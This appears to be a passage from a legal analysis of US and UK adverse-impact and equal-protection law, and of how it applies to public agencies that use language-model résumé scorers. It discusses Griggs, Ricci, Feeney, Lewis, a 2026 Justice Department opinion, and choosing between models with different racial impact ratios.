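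The inconsistency matters most, because small differences in score decide who makes the certificate. Published criteria did not prevent it in Chen and Xiao's test. Scoring each application five times and averaging the results would cut the random variation by more than half, but it would not remove a consistent preference for AI-written prose, since every run would share it. The findings about salary matter least, since most federal pay follows published grades.

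That preference creates a problem when an agency asks applicants to write without AI, as the Merit Hiring Plan's essay questions did. If software scored those answers, it could reward applicants who ignored the instruction.

Selectivity is also a concern under the rule of many. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps reappeared when they prompted the model to accept only the top 10%, and an agency may refer exactly that share. It would be safer to have the model score each application against the plan without mentioning the cutoff, and to apply the cutoff afterwards.

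Agencies can run a name-swap test on their own scorer, with their own plan and prompt, before using it. The names are invented, so the test doesn't need the applicant-flow data that OPM now restricts. However, the Merit Hiring Plan may still bar an agency from acting on the result.

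## Is unintended adverse impact still unlawful for a public employer?

A public employer can still violate federal law by using a screening tool that rejects one group more often than another, even if nobody intended the disparity. Congress has not changed Title VII, and the Supreme Court has not overruled the decisions that interpret it this way. But in June 2026 the Justice Department adopted an interpretation of the statute under which few such claims would succeed, and agencies have begun removing the rules that explained how an employer could defend a test.

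### Who has to prove what

The rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had long employed Black workers at its Dan River power station in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company added two general ability tests to the high-school diploma it already required for the better departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, an impact ratio of 0.35. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were still performing well in those departments.

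The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without dissent. The Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Duke Power pointed out that the statute expressly permits professionally developed ability tests, but the Court accepted the EEOC's view that this provision protects only job-related tests.

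Congress extended Title VII to state, local and federal employers in 1972. This matters because the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids only intentional discrimination, as the Court held in *Davis*, the Washington police case.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the Court made these claims harder to win. Workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. The employer then had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that it was wrong. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote a three-step test into section 2000e-2(k) of title 42:

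1. The applicant must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes adverse impact.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) gives the example of showing that a practice predicts who will perform well.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less adverse impact that would meet its needs.

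The statute defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burden of persuasion as well as producing evidence, so the employer loses if the evidence on job-relatedness is evenly balanced. Applicants who win can receive back pay and an order to hire them, but not punitive damages or compensation for distress, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination.

Lower courts have long allowed such claims against federal agencies too, although a separate section of Title VII covers those agencies. The EEOC can sue private companies under Title VII, but it must leave suits against states and cities to the Justice Department. In February 2025 the department dropped four such cases, against fire departments in Durham, North Carolina, and Cobb County, Georgia, and against police in South Bend, Indiana, and in Maryland.

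### Each use of a list is a new violation

Civil service lists can last for years, so it matters when the period for filing a complaint begins. In 1995 Chicago gave a written test to more than 26,000 firefighter applicants. The city labelled everyone who scored at least 89 out of 100 "well qualified" and hired at random from that group. It told people who scored between 65 and 88 that they had passed but were unlikely to be called. The city later conceded that the cut score of 89 had a severe adverse impact on Black applicants, and a trial judge found that business necessity did not justify it.

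Crawford Smith, a Black applicant in the lower group, complained to the EEOC in March 1997, 14 months after Chicago announced the results. The deadline was 300 days. A federal appeals court held that the complaint was too late because the only discriminatory act had been sorting the scores.

In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the statute applies when an employer "uses" a practice that causes adverse impact, and that Chicago used its cut score each time it drew names from the top group. The city did so 11 times over about six years. The first round, in May 1996, was 319 days before Smith's complaint and so probably too early to count, but the later rounds gave the applicants a valid claim.

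Chicago's lower group resembles the qualified applicants who fall just below an agency's cutoff under the rule of many. By the same reasoning, an agency risks a new claim each time it draws on the same list of AI-generated scores. It is less clear whether a second agency "uses" the cut score when it hires from another agency's shared certificate. *Lewis* involved one employer, but "uses" seems to describe the second agency's conduct too.

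### The examination that the government gave up

The federal government has also been a defendant. From 1974, it used one written test, the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE), to fill more than 100 kinds of entry-level professional and administrative jobs. Black and Hispanic applicants passed far less often than white ones. In 1979, Angel Luevano and other rejected applicants sued, arguing that the government had not shown that the test was related to all those jobs.

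The Carter administration agreed to settle in January 1981, in its last days in office. The Reagan administration renegotiated some terms, and that November a court approved the settlement as a consent decree, which made it enforceable in court. OPM had to phase out PACE, develop examinations for particular occupations, and validate any that had adverse impact. The decree also let agencies hire graduates with high grades without the usual competition.

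OPM believed that PACE predicted performance, but because the parties settled, no court decided whether it did. OPM abolished the test in 1982 with no replacement ready, and agencies filled many of the jobs without a competitive examination for most of the decade. New tests arrived in 1990, but agencies made little use of them and came to rely instead on a long multiple-choice questionnaire about the applicant's education and experience, a forerunner of the self-ratings that the Merit Hiring Plan later banned. The route for graduates with high grades did little for Black and Hispanic applicants, and in 2000 the Merit Systems Protection Board recommended ending it.

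On 1 August 2025 a federal judge ended the decree at the Justice Department's request. Critics of adverse-impact law can fairly cite this history, since the government abandoned a test that may have been good and replaced it with weaker methods. But the settlement called for validated examinations, and much of the damage to merit hiring came from OPM going eight years without one.

### The Justice Department's reading

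The end of the decree fitted a wider policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing adverse-impact rules. The order aimed to eliminate adverse-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department says its legal opinion of 9 June 2026 helps carry out that order.

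The opinion came from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked in February whether the adverse-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that they were not, but argues that the statute itself can survive if courts read it narrowly.

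The office argues that nearly every hiring method has an adverse impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability will look at its results by race and change its methods to even them out. The office considers this a decision based on race, and concludes that a government violates equal protection when it pressures employers to make it. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city had thrown out a firefighters' promotion test because of its racial results. To avoid the conflict, the office would treat adverse impact only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. It took the idea from Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci* and the method from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

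In the office's view, all three steps of the statutory test then need limits.

Applicants must show that the challenged practice, not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the gap between groups. They must allege facts that make this plausible when they file suit, then prove it as the case proceeds.

To establish business necessity, the employer only has to show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, knowledge tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school diplomas are job-related. Only a practice with no plausible link to the job could lead to liability.

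Applicants must prove that an alternative practice would have less adverse impact and be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The office reasons that refusing an alternative suggests a hidden motive when the alternative has no drawbacks, but not when it is expensive.

The office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules are therefore unlawful. It counted 34 items that employers must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validation and 25 for construct validation, and said that supplying them goes far beyond what Title VII requires. It also rejected the defence that the Guidelines require validation only where there is adverse impact, because an employer often cannot know whether there is any until it checks.

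### The replies

On 1 July 2026 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has always covered more than motives, because since 1964 it has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the office cited no evidence that the traditional rule pushes employers into race-based decisions, and that it relied on an opinion Scalia wrote alone.

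The point about evidence has some force, because the opinion cites no data for its claim that nearly every hiring method produces a gap. The 2026 study of pymetrics found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of positions, which is far from nearly all. That result can't settle the matter, since it covers one group and one vendor, which tried to remove bias. *Ricci* is also mixed evidence. The office acknowledges that the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose an adverse-impact suit, which might show how far employers overreact to the threat, or just that one city misjudged the law.

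The office's position on the meaning of business necessity looks weak. The requirements it presumes to be job-related include aptitude tests and high-school diplomas, both of which the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and the company's history supports this. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and held that the lack of intent did not excuse the requirements.

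The text of the 1991 Act is a further difficulty. Congress said it was codifying "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. A standard of "convenient, or helpful" is lower than even the one in *Wards Cove*, which required a practice to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way". A presumption that tests are job-related also favors the employer on the one issue Congress required it to prove.

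The other two limits have more support. The statute requires proof of cause, and the Supreme Court called for a "robust causality requirement" in a 2015 housing case. The office goes further when it excludes "external factors". In *Griggs*, unequal schooling caused the diploma gap, but the company's diploma requirement turned that inequality into lost jobs. On alternatives, the 1991 Act refers courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Four justices, less than a majority, had said in 1988 that alternatives must be equally effective, which supports the office's standard.

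SIOP, the industrial psychologists' professional society, had opposed rescinding the Guidelines before the opinion appeared. Its professional standards also conflict with presuming that a whole class of test is valid, because they tie validity to a particular use of a score. On that view, an agency claiming that "aptitude tests are job-related" has to say which test, for which job and at what cut score before anyone can check the claim. SIOP agrees with the government that the Guidelines are dated, and much of its case for validation doesn't depend on adverse impact, since an employer that skips validation may hire worse people.

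### What changed in 2026 and what did not

Several agencies have their own copy of the Guidelines, so there is no single text to repeal. OPM deleted its reference to them on 31 July, which affects hiring by federal agencies. The Labor Department's version, which applied to federal contractors, ended on 26 October as part of the repeal described in Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* (2026). The EEOC's copy, in part 1607 of title 29, matters most to states and cities. HR Daily Advisor (2026) wrongly called the Labor Department's version the only one in federal regulations.

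The EEOC plans to repeal its copy in two parts. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), the commission's agenda projected a final rule repealing the interpretive parts, including the validation framework, for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The firm said the commission had not offered that rule for public comment. Repealing the record-keeping duties requires public comment first. As of early December, there were no reports that the commission had published the interpretive repeal.

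The EEOC is changing other rules that affect public employers. It has voted to rescind its guidance on screening by arrest and conviction records, a subject on which the Office of Legal Counsel had criticised it. Its July proposal to end workforce reports also covers reports from state and local governments and public school systems, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

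None of this amends Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the June opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, but OPM has also rewritten its own rules to match. The opinion affects federal applicants more directly because the EEOC also hears administrative appeals in discrimination complaints against federal agencies. But applicants can go on to federal court, where the opinion is only an argument that judges can reject. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. That weakens the EEOC's old guidelines and the new opinion equally. As of early December, no court had been reported to have adopted or rejected the opinion's reading.

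Private applicants can still sue, and they may use the traditional test. State law can also make unintended adverse impact unlawful. Illinois, for example, amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to forbid employers from using AI in hiring when it has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. State laws of this kind cover state and local governments but do not bind federal agencies.

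Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on a written EEOC interpretation, even if the commission later withdraws it. The June opinion came from the Justice Department, so relying on it alone would probably not give an employer this protection. Repealing the Guidelines would not obviously help either, because a repeal without a replacement leaves employers nothing to rely on. Ogletree Deakins describes the result as the loss of a safe harbour while the liability remains, and leaves open whether courts will still find the old validation principles persuasive.

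A tool that a city buys in 2026 may still be ranking applicants in 2030, when the next administration is in office. Under *Lewis*, each new use can give rise to a claim.

### A résumé screener under both readings

Suppose a state agency uses a language model to score résumés for claims examiner jobs and rejects everyone below a cut score. As in the earlier example, 30% of the 600 applicants in group A pass, compared with 20% of the 400 in group B, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

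On the traditional reading, a rejected applicant from group B has a good case at the first step. The practice is easy to identify because the software assigned every score and the agency applied one cutoff to all of them. The impressions of twenty human readers would be harder to challenge. If the agency had mixed the scores inseparably with unrecorded judgements, the statute would let the applicant challenge the whole process as one practice.

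The Office of Legal Counsel's reading makes this step harder. The agency could argue that group B's applicants had less relevant experience, and that this outside factor caused the gap. The applicant would need facts to rebut that argument before getting access to the agency's records, but usually knows only about their own rejection. Published audits of the same model may not help much, since their results depend on the prompt and the task.

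The two readings differ most at the second step. Suppose the agency has checked its 60 most recent hires and found a correlation of 0.24 between the model's scores and job performance, just short of statistical significance. On the traditional reading, the agency has to persuade the judge that the score is job-related, and this study might not be enough without a sound job analysis and evidence that the model applies the rating plan correctly. On the office's reading, the agency would hardly need the study, because experience plainly matters to the job and scoring résumés is a rational way to measure it.

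The opinion does not list AI scores among the practices it presumes to be job-related, so an applicant could argue that the presumption doesn't cover them. An applicant who could show that the model rewarded AI-written prose might win even under the office's standard, because that preference has no plausible link to deciding claims. But the applicant would have to find the preference first. When neither side can explain a score, the office's rule makes the applicant bear the consequences, whereas the traditional rule makes the employer bear them. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that these systems can turn away qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. The former officials also argued in their rebuttal that the opinion would let employers use unvalidated AI tools.

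The third step may become easier with software. An employer can compare two written examinations only by giving both to real candidates, but an agency can rescore the same 1,000 résumés in an afternoon with a different model or prompt and see whether the gap shrinks. If a second model passed 30% of group A and 27% of group B, and agreed with trained raters just as well, it would be a strong alternative under either reading. Human raters would be a weaker alternative under the office's reading, because they would need 200 hours at 12 minutes a résumé and the agency could defeat the claim by pointing to the cost. Under the traditional reading, a court could weigh that cost against a gap that affects dozens of applicants. Under both readings, the applicant needs the résumés and scores, which the agency holds.

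### A British test that nobody could explain

British law directly addresses gaps in pass rates that nobody can explain. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing, required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. A 2010 consultants' report found that ethnic-minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and that candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The estimated chance of either gap arising at random was one in a thousand. Nobody could identify what in the test caused them.

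Forty-nine employees, led by an immigration officer named Essop, claimed indirect discrimination, the British term for adverse impact. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and is not "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Court of Appeal held that the employees had to show why the test disadvantaged their group. It reasoned that otherwise nobody could tell whether a particular person had failed for the same reason.

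The UK Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Lady Hale wrote that the Act has never required an explanation of why a rule disadvantages one group more than another. Claimants need to show a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, and they can often do so with statistics. She addressed the Court of Appeal's worry by allowing the employer to show that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not finishing. The employer can also justify the test, which Lady Hale said carries no stigma. The court sent the case back to an employment tribunal without deciding whether the Home Office could justify its test.

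If the Home Office had scored its candidates with a language model, the employees would have been in much the same position, because they could have proved the gap without knowing how the model worked. US applicants could bring a similar claim under the traditional reading of Title VII. But under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employer could defend an unexplained gap by offering any plausible reason for using the test.

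## What does equal protection forbid, and can a biased tool be corrected?

A US agency that found an unexplained gap like the Home Office's would probably want to close it, but the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits how it can do so. A public employer may not set out to reject people of a particular race or sex, and it can also break the law by changing its results to help the group that did worse.

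### Unequal results and the purpose behind them

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants failed Test 21, the police entry test, at about four times the rate of white applicants. The rejected applicants relied on the Constitution because Title VII did not yet cover government employers when the suit began in 1970. An appeals court held that a gap that large made the test unconstitutional unless the police could show that the test measured job performance.

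The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a neutral rule does not violate equal protection just because it burdens one race more than another. A challenger has to trace the gap to a discriminatory purpose. Justice Byron White reasoned that white applicants who failed Test 21 would have had no constitutional claim, so Black applicants who failed it had none either. That argument is weak, since a white applicant could not have complained that the test mostly excluded white people. White argued more persuasively that the appeals court's rule would have put in doubt the many tax, welfare and licensing laws that fall more heavily on poorer groups.

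Unequal results can still be evidence of discriminatory purpose. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused permits to about 200 Chinese laundry owners while granting them to nearly everyone else, and no neutral reason could explain the pattern. In the police case, other facts suggested that the department had not intended to discriminate. It had actively recruited Black officers, and 44% of its recruits since August 1969 had been Black.

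Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court explained what "purpose" means. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every nonveteran. Helen Feeney, a state employee, got the second-highest score on a 1971 examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. In 1973 she got the third-highest score on another but ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, mainly because the military had never drafted women and had limited how many could enlist.

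Massachusetts legislators knew that most veterans were men, and Feeney argued that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. It held that a discriminatory purpose means officials "selected or reaffirmed" a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Inevitable harm can strongly suggest such a purpose, but the state had a legitimate reason for rewarding veterans, and its rule also disadvantaged about 1.9 million men.

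Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that a legislature can intend both to help one group and to hold another back. Until 1971 the state had exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, and Marshall thought this showed that legislators knew about the harm and cared about it only in traditionally female work. The majority answered that the exemption dated from 1896 and preserved an older practice of hiring by sex. Because the gap was so large, Marshall would have required the state to prove that sex played no part.

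Equal protection also does little for a public employee singled out for arbitrary treatment. Anup Engquist, a food standards specialist, lost her job at Oregon's agriculture department in 2002. A jury rejected her claims of discrimination by race, sex and national origin, but found that an assistant director and a co-worker had treated her differently for "arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons". In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court held that public employees cannot bring such "class-of-one" claims, which do not depend on belonging to any group. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the majority was using a meat axe where the law called for a scalpel, as PLANSPONSOR reported.

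Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that personnel decisions are subjective and rest on many factors that are hard to quantify, so treating similar people differently is normal. An earlier case had allowed a class-of-one claim against a village over property regulation, where officials' departures could be judged against a clear standard. Roberts's reasoning applies poorly to software, because when a platform scores the same CV above and below a fixed cutoff, as Talenteria did in Privacy International's test, the inconsistency is obvious. But the holding covers public employment in general, and Roberts also worried that government offices could not function if every personnel decision raised a constitutional question. An applicant who loses a job because of an inconsistent scoring tool probably has no equal protection claim and has to rely on merit statutes instead.

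### Where purpose lies when software does the scoring

An agency that gives a scoring tool each applicant's race has made a racial classification, which courts presume unconstitutional whatever the motive. A classification by sex needs what the Supreme Court called an "exceedingly persuasive justification". A small gain in accuracy would be a poor defence in either case. Ranking software for federal jobs, however, has to use veteran status, and *Feeney* allows this even though it favours men.

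Language models raise a harder problem because a score may change with the name on the résumé even when the model is not given the applicant's race. One could call this a covert racial classification, since two otherwise identical applications get different scores. The agency would answer that its officials never wanted that result and may not have known about it. The three cases do not settle the question because in each one people made the decision or wrote the rule.

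**Proxies.** Statisticians call any feature that closely tracks race or sex a proxy. Whether using one violates equal protection depends on why officials chose it. In Massachusetts, 47% of men over 18 were veterans compared with 0.8% of women, yet the Supreme Court treated veteran status as neutral. An agency that scores applicants by postcode or college in order to keep out Black applicants violates equal protection, but one that does so because the feature predicts how long people stay probably doesn't, however strong the correlation with race. Using the feature may still violate Title VII or the merit principle.

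Suppose an agency trains a model on ten years of its managers' hiring decisions, and those managers preferred men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, Helen Feeney argued that Massachusetts had imported the military's discrimination against women into its own hiring by giving veterans preference. The Court replied that the military's history was "not on trial". By that logic, training a model on another employer's biased decisions is not enough to prove discriminatory purpose. The agency in this example trained its model on its own past discrimination, so it is in a weaker position, especially if it knew about the bias or is under a court order to undo it.

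An agency may also discover a gap and keep the tool. *Feeney* covers policies that officials reaffirm as well as those they first adopt, so a decision to renew a contract counts. But knowing about the gap is not the same as intending it, and the Constitution permits an agency to keep the scorer because it is cheap or predicts performance well. If officials refuse an equally good replacement that costs no more, and don't explain why, the refusal can be evidence of intent. Marshall listed the available alternatives among the evidence of purpose, and the Office of Legal Counsel also treats such a refusal as a sign of intent, though it otherwise reads the law far more narrowly than he did.

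### The New Haven firefighters

An agency that acts on a gap takes a different risk, as the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took examinations for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a testing company $100,000 to design them. The company interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and surveyed most of them, deliberately including extra minority firefighters. It drew the written questions from manuals that the fire chiefs had approved, and gave candidates three months to study the relevant chapters. Two of the three assessors on each oral examination panel were from minority groups.

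The results were still very unequal:

| Examination | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 passed (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 passed (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city charter required each promotion to go to one of the three highest scorers. There were eight vacancies for lieutenant and seven for captain, so only the top ten lieutenant candidates and the top nine captain candidates could be promoted immediately. None of them was Black, and two were Hispanic.

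Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The civil service board held five public meetings. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the board that he had spent more than $1,000 on books and on paying a neighbour to record them, and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day. Christopher Hornick, a psychologist whose firm competed with the test's designer, said other methods would have had less adverse impact, but he also called the tests reasonably good and suggested that the board might certify the results and change the process next time. The board split two to two, so the results were not certified. Ricci, 16 other white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

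The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters under Title VII by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the city had discarded the test results because of the race of those who did well, which is intentional discrimination unless the city had a valid defence. The firefighters argued that avoiding adverse impact could never be a defence, or could be one only if the test actually violated the law. The city argued that an honest belief that the test violated the law was enough. Kennedy chose a standard between these positions, which he borrowed from equal protection cases about government programmes to remedy past discrimination. Before taking a race-based step to avoid adverse-impact liability, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

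A gap in pass rates alone does not meet that standard, even when the ratio is well below four-fifths. The employer also needs strong evidence that the test was not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact. New Haven never asked for the technical report on validity that its contract entitled it to.

The city pointed to three alternatives. It could have weighted the written and oral parts 30/70 instead of 60/40, which would have let it consider three Black candidates for the open posts. Kennedy found no evidence that this was an equally valid way to choose officers. It could have used banding, which meant rounding scores to whole numbers and treating ties as a single rank, but Kennedy held that adopting this after seeing the results would have been an unlawful adjustment of scores by race. It could also have watched candidates handle realistic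 tasks at an assessment centre, but Hornick had mentioned this only briefly, and Ricci had told the board that it would take years to develop.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city needed only good cause to doubt the tests. The 60/40 weighting came from a union contract, not a study of the job, and nearby Bridgeport had seen minority candidates do better after it gave the oral part more weight. Hornick, who had talked with at least 10,000 firefighters, said none had ever told him that the best multiple-choice scorer makes the best officer. Ginsburg was right that the weighting was poorly supported, and Kennedy was generous to presume that the union and the city had a rational reason for a formula that decided who was promoted. But the city discarded the results after seeing who had scored well, and had avoided evidence that might have supported the test. Justice Samuel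 Alito added that a jury could have found the legal worry to be a pretext for pleasing an influential pastor who supported the mayor.

Kennedy also tried to protect employers who keep their test results. He wrote that if New Haven certified the list and Black firefighters then sued, the city could defend itself by pointing to the liability it would have faced for discarding the list. But in 2011 a federal appeals court still allowed Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, to sue the city over the 60/40 weighting.

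Kennedy decided the case under the statute and left the constitutional question open. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this only postponed the question. He read Title VII as requiring race-based action whenever an employer would otherwise be liable for adverse impact. He reasoned that if the federal government may not discriminate by race, it may not pass laws that make employers do so. The absence of explicit quotas did not reassure him, because an employer that designed its hiring to reach a racial quota would still be discriminating, "just one step up the chain". To avoid this conflict, the Office of Legal Counsel in 2026 treated adverse impact only as evidence of hidden intent. Scalia had raised that reading but doubted the statute would allow it.

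### Adjusting scores or cut scores by group

The simplest way to close a gap between groups is to give one group extra points or a lower pass mark. In the 1980s the public employment service did something similar by converting jobseekers' aptitude scores into percentiles within their own racial group before referring them to employers. Congress banned this in 1991. Under section 2000e-2(l) of title 42, an employer may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

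Many technical fixes for biased software are therefore unlawful in hiring, including any that sets a separate threshold for each group. The ban protects applicants of every race and sex, including white applicants and men. An agency could argue that a résumé score isn't a "test", but this would help little, because adding points for race would still be intentional discrimination.

The statute bars separate cut scores even when a scorer consistently underrates how well one group will do the job, so the agency has to repair or replace the scorer for everyone. There is a serious argument for adjustment in that case, because a separate cut score would make the selection more accurate as well as more equal.

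Courts have been more flexible about physical tests. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who did 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), an appeals court held that standards may differ by sex if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding. That reasoning doesn't justify separate standards for résumés, because differences in how men and women describe their work aren't physiological.

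Banding remains possible if an agency decides on it in advance for a reason unrelated to race, such as measurement error.

### Dropping a feature

If a feature has nothing to do with the job, the merit principle is reason enough to remove it, and the agency doesn't need to mention race.

The legal risk is greater when the feature does predict performance and the agency drops it only to change the racial result. The leading precedent in the agency's favour is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). A New York county gave a police examination with 25 sections, then counted only nine, a combination that was valid and had less adverse impact. The appeals court held that wanting to reduce a test's adverse impact is not the same as intending to discriminate against white candidates, and that the county had scored everyone alike. Ginsburg relied on the case in *Ricci*. Following *Hayden* is now risky,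 because the county chose the sections after candidates had taken the examination, and the Court in *Ricci* distinguished sharply between designing a test and changing it once the results are known.

Dropping a feature may also achieve very little, as Gaebler's team found with names and colleges. It can even widen the gap if the lower-scoring group did well on that feature.

### Choosing between two equally valid models

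Suppose a state agency wants to buy a résumé scorer and tests two on past applications before it opens any vacancy. It expects 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and will refer the top 200. Half of all applicants could do the job.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with job performance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| People referred who would succeed | 134 of 200 | 134 of 200 |
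| Referred from group A | 144 (24%) | 126 (21%) |
| Referred from group B | 56 (14%) | 74 (18.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.58 | 0.88 |

This is a realistic possibility because a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance. Two models can predict success equally well from different evidence. For example, one might rely on unbroken years of service and the other on the quality of the work described.

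In practice, the agency would not know that the models were equally valid. With performance records for 100 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09. If Model 2's true correlation were 0.25, about 128 of its 200 referrals would succeed, six fewer than with Model 1, and the agency could not detect the difference from its data. If the agency searches through many versions for the best impact ratio, the winner's ratio will be partly due to luck, so the agency should check it on applications that it did not use in the search.

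An employer can argue that choosing Model 2 because of its impact ratio is lawful. Kennedy wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". Nobody has applied yet, so nobody loses a result they had earned, and the model applies the same rule to every applicant. In a 2022 article in the *California Law Review*, the law professor Pauline Kim argued that many race-aware steps in building an algorithm are not discrimination, so they don't need to be justified as affirmative action. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Kim, Emily Black and others went further, arguing that organisations should have a duty to make a reasonable search for a model with less adverse impact, because equally accurate models often exist.

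The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view, that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. In its reading, the victims are the members of the group that is "balanced down", here the 18 extra people from group A whom Model 1 would have referred. The office cites *Callais*, the 2026 voting rights case, for the principle that courts must apply the strictest scrutiny if race played a role in a government decision. It also cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy. The dissent shows that some justices agree with the office, but it isn't law.

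I find the office's position hard to reconcile with its own account of Title VII. The office accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact. If Model 2 is equally effective, the agency would risk liability whether it chose or rejected it. The office could reply that the agency may choose Model 2 for some other reason, but there is no other reason if the models differ only in their effect on the groups.

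The defenders' position also has a weak point. Under *Feeney*, the test is whether officials acted because of the effect on a group, and an agency that picks Model 2 for its impact ratio has done so. The best answer is that the agency wants to stop excluding capable people from group B, and accepts the loss to group A as Massachusetts accepted the loss to women. But Massachusetts was helping veterans, and courts are far more suspicious of a preference that depends on race.

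A state or city can reduce the risk by choosing a model for reasons that would matter whichever racial group benefited. It can reject a model whose scores change with the applicant's name, that favours AI-written prose or that gives the same résumé different scores. If Model 1 fails one of these checks, the agency has a reason other than the racial results to prefer Model 2. A federal agency has less choice, because the Merit Hiring Plan prohibits it from using racial statistics in designing any assessment.

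### Withdrawing a tool after the results are in

An agency that discards applicants' scores because of the racial result is in New Haven's position. A low impact ratio justifies what Kennedy called "a hard look" at the test, but the agency needs strong evidence of a defect before it can discard the scores. Many agencies with AI scorers could find that evidence more easily than New Haven could. The city had a job analysis, approved sources and an outside reviewer for its test, whereas an agency that bought a résumé scorer off the shelf may have no study linking its scores to the job.

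A malfunction is the easiest case. If the vendor changed the model halfway through the round, or the scorer rejected people for not using the word "officer", the agency can discard the scores and assess everyone again, because its reason has nothing to do with race. It should check for malfunctions in every round, not only when the results show a racial disparity, so that its explanation is believable.

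The Office of Legal Counsel's reading makes it harder for employers to lawfully discard unequal results. An employer can meet the *Ricci* standard only if it would probably have lost an adverse-impact case, and employers will rarely lose such cases if almost any plausible link to the job is a good defence.

Long-lasting lists add to the difficulty. Under *Lewis*, the Chicago firefighters' case, each new round of hiring from a list can give rise to a claim, while under *Ricci* the people near the top can sue if the agency drops the list because of race. The agency's safest course is to validate the tool before anyone applies. If it discovers a problem later, it can finish the current list and change the method for the next one, as Hornick suggested to New Haven. On the office's reading, even that could be challenged if the agency's purpose was to change the racial balance.

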